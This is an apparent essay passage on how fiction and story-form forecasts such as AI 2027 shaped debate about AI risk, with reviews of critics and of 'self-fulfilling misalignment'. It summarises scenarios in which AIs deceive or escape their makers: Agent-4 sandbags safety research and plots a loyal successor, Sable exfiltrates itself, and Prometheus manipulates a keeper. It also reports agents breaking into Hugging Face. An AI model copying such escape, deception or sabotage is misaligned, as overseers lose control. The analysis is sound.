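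Western films are also seen too widely for a clean test of their influence. No one mentioned Hungarian science fiction in the Budapest interviews. Vicsek and Pinter report that studies across several countries find Western influence worldwide, with distinct local traditions mainly in parts of Asia.

One explanation from the workshops is that the fear reflects Western history. Europeans justified ruling other peoples by claiming to be more intelligent, so they may expect a more intelligent machine to treat them the same way. This plausibly explains why Western writers chose the theme, but it is a less convincing reason to expect the fear only in the West, since colonised peoples experienced such treatment more directly.

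### Fiction in research papers

In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers, for "science fiction" and its variants. They found the term 175 times in 83 papers, or 1.4 per cent of the papers searched. In 31 of these the mention was trivial, such as a volunteer in a study of internet searching who wanted science fiction books. Of the other 52 papers, 21 named a particular work or author.

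Mentions rose from 2013, and 33 of the 83 papers date from 2015 to 2017. The conference also grew, so the raw count overstates the change. But the search would miss papers that discussed HAL or Isaac Asimov without using the words "science fiction", and novels that inspired researchers who never cited them. Jordan later planned to interview researchers about why they refer to fiction.

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and a considerable proportion of them connected loss of control with machines becoming conscious, self-aware or capable of moral feeling. One author expected AI to develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality", which is close to the reason HAL fights disconnection in the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Omohundro and Bostrom's idea of an indifferent machine, which needs no such awareness, had not replaced the older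 idea of a conscious one, even in academic journals.

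## 2017 to 2026: forecasts written as stories

From 2017, several researchers wrote their forecasts as stories, whereas Turing and Good had written arguments that mentioned stories. A scenario forecast tells the future as a sequence of events, usually dated and often with characters and dialogue, that the author presents as something that could really happen. Researchers had written fiction about AI before, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message", but that story made no dated predictions that readers could check.

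### The Omegas and Clippy

Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a tale about the Omegas, a secret team inside a company. They build Prometheus, an AI that is good at designing better AI, and keep it off the internet. Prometheus earns them money, first from small online jobs and then from animated films. They decide against selling computer games, because Prometheus's code would run on other people's machines and might help it escape. The Omegas use the profits to buy news companies and political influence, and eventually they run the world.

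In this version, Prometheus never escapes the Omegas' control, but everyone else loses control to the Omegas. Later in the book, Tegmark describes how Prometheus might break out by manipulating one of its keepers, as in Vernor Vinge's locked-house example. It imitates the man's dead wife and persuades him to connect her old laptop.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" on his website in 2022. The title refers to Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office. In the story, an AI model has read about paperclip maximisers in its training text and works out that behaving like one could earn it far more reward. It escapes over the network, copies itself and takes over. Gwern links many of the steps to real research papers. The links are good evidence that the ingredients exist, but they don't show that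 the ingredients would combine in this order, which is doubtful.

### A forecast that came due

Neither story is tied to a specific year. Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay from August 2021, describes the future year by year, so readers can now check its predictions against what happened. Kokotajlo did so himself in an interview, Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

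He had expected AI training runs costing more than $100 million, an American fight with China over chips, and models that write "notes to self" before answering. All of these happened, though the chip controls came in 2022, two years earlier than he expected. He also expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026. But he thought new chip factories would open sooner than they did, and that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate networks for people of different politics. He told Asterisk that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but that its effects are hard to measure.

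One of his correct predictions rested on faulty reasoning. He predicted capable AI agents for 2025 because he expected companies to train language models on games such as *Diplomacy*. Companies trained them on mathematics, programming and web research instead, and capable agents still arrived in 2025.

The record is impressive for an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT, though selection may explain part of it. Many people made predictions about AI in 2021, and an author whose predictions had turned out badly would not have been interviewed about them.

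### How AI 2027 was made

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025).

The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would plausibly follow from the one before, until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act as companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

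Numerical forecasts accompany the story, but not all of them shaped it. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained why in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team estimated computing power early and used the results in the story. Its forecasts of when AI would match the best programmers, and how fast AI would improve after that, came later. By then, moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team used these later forecasts mostly to explain its reasoning.

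The year in the title of AI 2027 partly reflects an earlier forecast. When the work began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do all human intellectual work, so he thought it as likely to come before then as after. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was later. The authors defended 2027 as the single most likely year, which is consistent with a later median if enough of the probability is spread over later years.

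### Two endings

In *AI 2027*, an American company called OpenBrain uses each AI system to help build the next. China steals one of these systems in February 2027, which narrows OpenBrain's lead. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and gives people's wishes about as much weight as people give the wishes of insects.

Agent-4 is an indifferent machine, and it doesn't try to escape because it expects the company to let it design its successor. It does its work and secretly plans to make the successor loyal to itself. When an older AI tests copies of Agent-4 by adding random noise to them, the copies get better at some safety research, as if the noise had disrupted a deliberate effort to do it badly. Somebody leaks a warning about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to carry on while China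 is two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the company carries on. The AI systems gradually take over the economy and build robot factories, and in 2030, when they no longer need human help, they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and gets it right in the few months it has, though power may end up in very few hands. In both endings the American and Chinese systems make a deal, as the American and Soviet computers did in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966).

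The authors thought the race ending more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for some time to write a good ending that depended less on luck and had a slowdown long enough to be safe, but could not find political events that seemed realistic. He considers this a lesson from the exercise, but it is weak evidence about the world, because writers can fail to imagine a route that exists. In July 2026 the same organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a long slowdown in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The authors offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

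Millions of people, including Vice President JD Vance, have read the 2025 scenario, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Researchers have also used the scenario as source material in an experiment on training language models.

### How it has fared

AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and returned to the subject in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a separate check that MIT Technology Review made in December.

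| Prediction | What happened | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025: companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Broadly correct | AI Futures Project |
| Mid-2025: the best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| June 2025: leading AI companies are worth $500 billion | OpenAI was, by October | AI Futures Project |
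| Late 2025: the leading company earns at a rate of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
| Mid-2026: China begins nationalising AI research | No sign of it by August | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| Late 2026: the stock market has risen 30% in the year | It had not | Newsroom America |
| Late 2026: 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | No such protest | Newsroom America |

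From the numerical predictions, the authors estimated in February 2026 that the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, and in August at 70 to 90 per cent. The second estimate leaves out some older predictions, including the one for programming scores in mid-2025. They had expected a gain of 13 points on that test and the best model gained 2.5, so dropping it may account for part of the increase. But Johannes Haus, a consultant who divided the scenario into 66 testable claims, also arrived at about 70 per cent, which makes the authors' estimates easier to trust.

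The result also depends on which forecast they compare progress with. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of programming task that AI can complete. Progress on that measure has almost exactly matched a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but has been only two-thirds as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained a mistake.

The scenario's predictions about society were less accurate than its predictions about the machines. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes this criticism in the magazine's check, and the bottom rows of the table support it.

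Writing the near-term forecasts as a story apparently did not make them less accurate. People who answered an ordinary forecasting survey expected a score of 88 per cent on the same programming test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected too little progress over 18 months.

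All of this concerns the part of the story that was easiest to predict. The authors made their predictions through 2026 largely by extending existing trends, and they say that the rest is much less certain. Predicting revenue and computing power correctly for 18 months does not show that a forecaster can predict whether an AI would secretly plan against its makers.

### The moving date

After publication, the authors first moved their dates later. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything went from 2028 to about 2030. The dates then began to move earlier, and in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

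The largest change came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. They relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mainly because of AI. They calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the story. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive model.

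Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and these authors publish each change with their reasons. But Newsroom America notes that METR relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic, including some staff estimates. A date that one report can move by a year or more is a poor basis for life plans, whether it is near or distant.

### What detail adds and what it costs

Kokotajlo argues for writing stories because detail tests an idea. He told Asterisk that writing out the steps can show that a possibility that seemed absurd makes sense, or that one that seemed reasonable has a plot hole you cannot fix. Writing a story also raises new questions. For the 2021 essay, he had to decide what chatbots would say about their own place in the world, which hardly anyone was discussing. People who argue about "fast" and "slow" progress may also discover what they disagree about once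 each has written down what they expect to happen in a given month.

Every detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five happening is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. Adding a sixth step at 80 per cent lowers it to about 26 per cent. Kokotajlo accepts this and says a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims.

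Unfortunately, detail also makes a story easier to believe. At a conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. An invasion supplies a reason for the break, and the forecasters seem to have judged the story by its coherence.

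The arithmetic can also make an ending look less likely than it is. The steps may share a cause, so the later ones become almost certain once the first has happened. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance and each of the other four then has a 95 per cent chance, the total is 65 per cent rather than 33. Other stories may also lead to the same ending. If the five-step story has a 33 per cent chance and two different stories have 10 per cent each, the ending has a 53 per cent chance.

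On AXRP, Lifland gave another reason not to write only what is most likely. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likeliest event will leave it out every time. But the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52 per cent, so the uneventful story is probably wrong. The writer has to include some surprise, even though the one he picks will almost certainly be wrong. The authors faced this problem when they chose Agent-4's goals, and Lifland recalled giving their choice a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

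### Sable

In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky described the Poland experiment as a warning about detailed forecasts. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a detailed story three chapters long.

Their AI, Sable, belongs to a company called Galvanic, which runs it overnight on hard math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Marvin Minsky had used the same problem in his example of a machine that consumes the earth. Sable gets a copy of itself out of the company's computers, obtains money and recruits people to work for it. Eventually it releases a virus that causes cancer, and people give AI more and more computing power, hoping it will find a cure.

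Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow their story. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger program. You cannot predict its moves, or you would play as well as it does, but you can predict that you will lose. This is a fair answer to the objection that each added step makes a story less likely. But it also means that the story supports their conclusion no more than a made-up chess game would, so their confidence has to come from the book's other chapters. The comparison also favors their case, because people agree on what a chess program's goal is but not on what an AI's would be.

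Like the scenario, the book reached politicians. Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026, according to an anniversary post by Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026).

### Critics and replies

Criticism of the mathematics in *AI 2027* was more useful than some critics' objection that it was fiction. By METR's measure, the length of programming task that AI could complete had been doubling about every four months since 2024, and *AI 2027* suggested that later doublings might come faster. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The projected task length therefore reaches infinity on the same date whether AI starts with tasks of a minute or a day.

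In 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, argued that the authors had too little evidence for such a curve, and that a graph they had published did not match their model. The authors changed the model that July, which moved its median date back by a year and a half, and later replaced the graph. Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of titotal's points about the model but thought the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. He conceded that changing how much the doublings speed up can still alter the results a lot.

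Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, objects to the later part of the story. "You can't just drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures" that have developed over decades, Castagna said in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. Kokotajlo has answered a similar criticism by pointing to his record. In 2021 he expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he puts the real number in the billions. But an army cannot hand over its command system as quickly, or with as little permission, as a person can start using a chatbot. In the story, officials hand over these powers because they fear that China will do it first. Castagna's objection is strongest if real officials turn out to be less afraid, or slower to act, than those in the story.

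The authors invited people who disagreed to write their own scenarios and offered prizes for the best. Lifland said the entries were less exciting than the team had hoped. Most critics preferred to criticize the original scenario, which is easier than writing one that others can check.

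## 2007 to 2026: does resemblance to fiction discredit a forecast?

*AI 2027* is written as a story, so critics who call it fiction have a point. But people have made the same complaint about forecasts that Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro set out as plain arguments. People who say "That's science fiction" may be making any of several objections, and answering one doesn't answer the others. They may mean that the idea came from a novel, that the need for drama distorted it, that it serves the people who promote it, or that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing.

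### Ideas that came from novels

A forecast of runaway machines could be sound even if the simplest objection to it is accurate. Scientists may have got the idea from novels, which are not evidence, but people can get an idea in one place and find support for it in another. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. Physicists then had to find out whether splitting an atom releases enough neutrons to split others. They could not learn this from Wells's fiction, which also described a gravity-blocking substance that nobody has ever found.

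The origin of an idea does matter when its only support is that many people believe it. If ten people say that a bridge is closed, that is good evidence, unless they all heard it from the same man. Likewise, if thousands of people expect machines to rebel because they saw the same film, their agreement provides no evidence beyond the film itself. This weakens any appeal to the number of signatures on an open letter, but not Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, because readers can check that argument without knowing where he got it.

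Asking what supports a forecast is more useful than asking whether it resembles fiction. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics that advanced AI would depend on. Many gave probabilities and dates, which the reviewers think make guesses look objective. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and scholar Dejan Grba writes that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can calibrate a prediction of it against earlier cases. That is right, but the lack of earlier cases also prevents anyone from calculating that the danger is negligible.

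Grba is less convincing about Bostrom. He sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would conceive of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't require that, because his paperclip machine seeks power only to help it make paperclips. Grba's objection applies instead to the films, in which machines want domination for its own sake.

### Selection for drama

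Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes loss of control is a real danger, was one of the first to complain about the films. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he writes that people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time when he brings up advanced AI.

Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. Such an ending may be much more likely than a victory over robot soldiers, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Even a novelist who didn't care about fun would have to choose one course of events, whereas a forecaster can list several or admit to not knowing. Yudkowsky parodies a novelist who tries to write like a forecaster. The hero creeps into an alien spaceship carrying a weapon that has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword, a 20 per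 cent chance of being a crowbar and a 45 per cent chance of being a black discus from Stonehenge.

He also thinks that people who start from a film skip most of the process of ruling out possibilities. In twenty questions, twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one object from about a million. After eighteen answers only four are left, so the player has ruled out nearly every object before naming one. Somebody who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is naming an object before asking a single question. People then take their next questions from the film too, such as who will win the war, and forget to ask whether there would be a war.

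Careful readers also make the mistake of treating fiction as evidence. During a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a link and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was using details about a fictional character to defend a claim about the real world.

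Yudkowsky probably overestimates how much films sway people. He relies partly on research into priming, in which a glimpse of a word is supposed to change later judgements, and psychologists have since failed to repeat many of those results. Pictures of menacing machines from films only slightly affected American opinion in 2020. But his account of how films shape a conversation doesn't depend on the priming research.

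Drama distorts in more than one direction, so correcting for it need not make a disaster look less likely, although critics often assume it must. It overrepresents villains, battles and narrow escapes, and leaves out disasters that are too sudden to film or too slow to hold an audience. A reader who corrects for this should stop expecting a film's plot, but has learned little about the size of the risk.

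Forecasters choose memorable examples too. The paperclip machine is famous partly because it is funny. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom and Max Tegmark tell "wonderful stories" that make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't show where the greatest risk lies.

### Who benefits from the warning

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thought the forecasts revealed more about the people who made them than about machines. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang observes that technology companies already pursue growth this way. He suggests that their owners, who would rather not think about capitalism ending, have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

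Scott Alexander, who later rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027*, answered Ted Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies resemble runaway machines but denied that this makes the machines imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argued, but nobody concludes that the plants are impossible. To show how easy it is to accuse people of projection, he suggested in parody that Einstein believed in black holes because star physicists suck up all the university funding. He added that the theory of runaway AI came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up later.

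Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang's subject was capitalism and that he hadn't tried to prove AI safe. That is mostly fair, but one of them quoted a passage in which Chiang does dispute the forecast. He writes that superintelligence is so vague an idea that it might just as well be a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems nobody understands. But such a mathematician could still be dangerous, as in Marvin Minsky's earlier example of a machine that consumes the earth to prove a theorem.

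The likeness to companies may even strengthen the forecasters' case. Alexander notes that everyone at Facebook knows people value their friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. If an organisation made up entirely of people can ignore what people care about, it is easier to believe that a machine could. In a paper included in Bareis and colleagues' review, Leggett treats the corporate market as a machine that already manipulates people better than any person could.

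The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres focus more on beliefs than on money. Their 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, groups transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to eugenics, and treat the promise of utopia and the fear of apocalypse as parts of the same ideology.

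There is evidence for some of this. Several of these movements shared members and mailing lists, and Grba recounts that Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians list in 1996, for which he apologised in 2023. That is a good reason to scrutinise the future Bostrom wants, but no reason to doubt his claim that a very intelligent machine could have a pointless goal.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley take for granted. But it covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cost lives. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who expects AI to kill everybody within thirty years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

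In an interview published by Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, the science journalist Adam Becker says that technology leaders have found an ideology that persuades them their own interests match humanity's. He thinks it rests partly on "bad readings of science fiction". He mocks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for proposing to tackle climate change by building a superintelligence and asking it for three things. His criticism of the industry's promises resembles Norbert Wiener's warning about wishes. Becker is equally critical of warnings about AI doom. According to Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, he called his review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". A useful idiot helps a cause without meaning to, so the title suggests that the two men are sincere and that the industry profits anyway.

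Grba explains how leading AI companies might profit from warning about artificial general intelligence. They say it could be disastrous in the wrong hands, and argue that only firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build it, which would favour the leading companies themselves.

An interested party's warning deserves less weight than a disinterested one's. Suppose you think a technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. A disinterested expert would warn you 90 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it were not, so the expert's warning should raise your estimate to 50 per cent. A company that gains from sounding the alarm might also warn you 90 per cent of the time if the technology were dangerous, but 60 per cent of the time if it were not. Its warning should raise your estimate only to about 14 per cent. If the company were equally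 likely to warn you either way, you should ignore the warning and keep your estimate at 10 per cent, since the company's motive is no reason to lower it.

People on both sides have interests at stake. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the harm they do. One of the sceptics they quote is Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, which develops AI. California's governor cited the burden on AI companies as one reason for vetoing a bill on catastrophic risks. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. A reader who discounted everyone's word for such reasons would still have the arguments to consider.

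### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords similarly called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

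Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. Such talk is supposed to do this by increasing investment in AI, letting executives dominate the policy debate, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist. They ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it distracts anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. The Californian governor who vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks also signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes.

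Swoboda and colleagues conclude that claims that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms are largely unsupported. But their examples show only that present harms still get some attention, and the dispute is over whether they would otherwise get more. Bareis and colleagues think some diversion is inevitable, because politicians and the public can attend to only so much. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be trade-offs, for instance if work to remove bias from training data does nothing to prevent extinction.

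*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best evidence, from three experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

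The alarming headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they still rated present harms as more likely. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results, but any distracting effect the headlines have is too small or unreliable to show up consistently.

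Reading five headlines is also a poor model of how governments spend their time over several years, which is the concern raised in *Nature*. Newspapers, at least, have not neglected AI's present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news from 27 countries, found that existential risk made up a small part of the coverage of AI's dangers.

Even if the warnings did distract people, that would not make them false. A hospital that prepares for an epidemic may postpone hip operations, and those patients have a real complaint about its priorities, but the epidemic may still come.

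### Dismissing a forecast because it sounds like a film

The opposite mistake is to ignore a forecast because it sounds like a film. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote in 2020 that the association with science fiction had deterred academics from studying existential risk from AI. They worked on the subject themselves, which put them in a good position to notice this and gave them some reason to complain about it. Swoboda and colleagues found that by 2025 sceptics of the risk were the ones who had published very little scholarly work, arguing mostly in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces.

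Believers in AI risk have catalogued the sceptics' arguments, but not always neutrally. A 2023 survey of "AI risk skepticism" by Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy sorts the arguments by the type of mistaken thinking involved, so it has no category for sceptics who turn out to be right.

Almost any future with advanced machines resembles some story, so resemblance to fiction is poor evidence against a forecast and can't help anyone choose between forecasts. A future in which AI cures most diseases and people live contentedly beside it resembles Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and one in which people come to depend on machines that nobody understands resembles E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops".

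The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticises *Nature*'s editorial on other grounds in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price thinks people should accept no more risk than that from a technology that could kill everyone.

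By that standard, many film plots might deserve an inquiry, since few people could prove that the chance of an alien invasion is below one in ten million. Price replies that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny. This doesn't settle the matter, because the critics dispute those probabilities. But Price's rule only requires people to investigate a warning, which they can do without believing it.

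Sceptics have better arguments than the comparison with films. Some say people would have many chances to intervene before a superintelligence could hurt them. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer. Others note that until machines could run the whole economy, an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could probably trade, persuade or deceive its way to whatever it needed. Their answer relies largely on defining a superintelligence as far better than people at practically everything. That definition doesn't settle how soon anyone could build such a machine, or whether weaker systems would reveal the danger first.

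### What a story can establish

Grba writes that science fiction's only serious use is to supply metaphors for thought experiments about society and the human condition. He says it can't provide valid foresight because its writers write for entertainment. He is right about foresight, but thought experiments can do more than he allows.

A single case can refute a claim that something can never happen. Suppose an engineer says that a robot which may not harm anyone is safe, even if it has no duty to prevent harm. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", Susan Calvin gives a counterexample in which such a robot lets a falling weight hit a man. It doesn't matter that Calvin and the robot are imaginary, because the engineer can reread the rule and see that it permits this.

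This works only if the story is fair. If the plan fails only because the author invented a convenient fact, the reader learns nothing about the plan. Arthur C. Clarke's telephone network becomes conscious only because he says it does, so his story doesn't reveal a gap in anyone's plan for such a network. Even a fair story shows only that the rules allow an outcome, not that anyone could build the machine. Wells's gravity-blocking substance makes sense within his story, but that doesn't show that anyone could make it.

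A story can't show how likely its events are. If a thousand novelists write about rebellious robots and ten write about obedient ones, a reader learns what novelists like to write about. Estimating a probability requires counting how often similar systems have failed, or working out how often the conditions for failure would arise. But engineers can act without that estimate if a story exposes a gap that would be easy to close and disastrous to leave open.

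### After July 2026

When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, people immediately compared the incident to films. In *I think this is the craziest thing I've ever read*, Bregman (2026) warned readers that his summary would sound "like a bad science fiction movie" but said that the events had really happened.

The journalist Eoin Higgins remained sceptical. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, published that October, he blames the panic on commentators who accepted the industry's own account of how powerful its agents are (Higgins, 2026). He argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, and that they followed a logical path to an outside server rather than cheating or hacking. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI, and of anyone who imagined a malicious machine. But Omohundro's chess robot has no malice either,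 and it also follows a logical path through whatever its owner has left open.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had changed his mind earlier. In 2016, responding to the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, he asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though Swoboda and colleagues note that he was thinking of people misusing it, not machines escaping.

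## 2025 and 2026: stories about AI as training data for AI

For most of this history, stories about AI could affect machines only by influencing the people who built, funded or regulated them. Stories can affect language models more directly, because the models' training text includes novels, film summaries, essays on AI safety and forecasts such as *AI 2027*. A story about a machine that resists its makers may therefore influence how a real one behaves, although neither the novelists nor the forecasters planned this.

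In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, gave the name *self-fulfilling misalignment* to the hypothesis that text describing badly behaved AI makes models trained on it behave badly. If he is right, warnings about AI could help cause the behavior they describe.

### How a story could become behaviour

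A language model learns to predict text in pretraining, and in the process it learns spelling, facts and how different kinds of characters tend to act. If most passages about an AI facing shutdown go on to describe it fighting back, the model learns that fighting back is a likely continuation. The model has no settled character at this stage and can continue a speech by either a saint or a murderer.

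The company then trains the model to play one character, a helpful assistant, by giving it sample conversations and rewarding good answers, a stage called post-training. When somebody uses the finished model, the conversation usually begins with instructions such as "You are an AI assistant", and the model produces what such an assistant would say or do next. It mostly behaves as the company taught it in situations that resemble its post-training, but in unfamiliar ones it may do what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do.

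A model can also learn a habit from a description alone. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an earlier experiment, researchers had invented a scenario where a chicken producer called Jones Foods influenced Claude's training. About 150,000 transcripts from that experiment ended up in the pretraining data of Claude Opus 4, without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that an early version of the model sometimes treated the fiction as fact. In one exchange, a tester asked the model how it was,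 and it generated a reminder to itself to put the interests of Jones Foods first.

Jones Foods is such an odd detail that it can hardly have come from anywhere else, so this is unusually good evidence that a model copied a character from its training text. But the copying occurred mostly when a prompt used the experiment's special formatting or asked about animal welfare, and extra training largely removed it. Anthropic also ran several small experiments and concluded that the transcripts were very unlikely to have affected the model's behaviour more widely.

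### An experiment with four models

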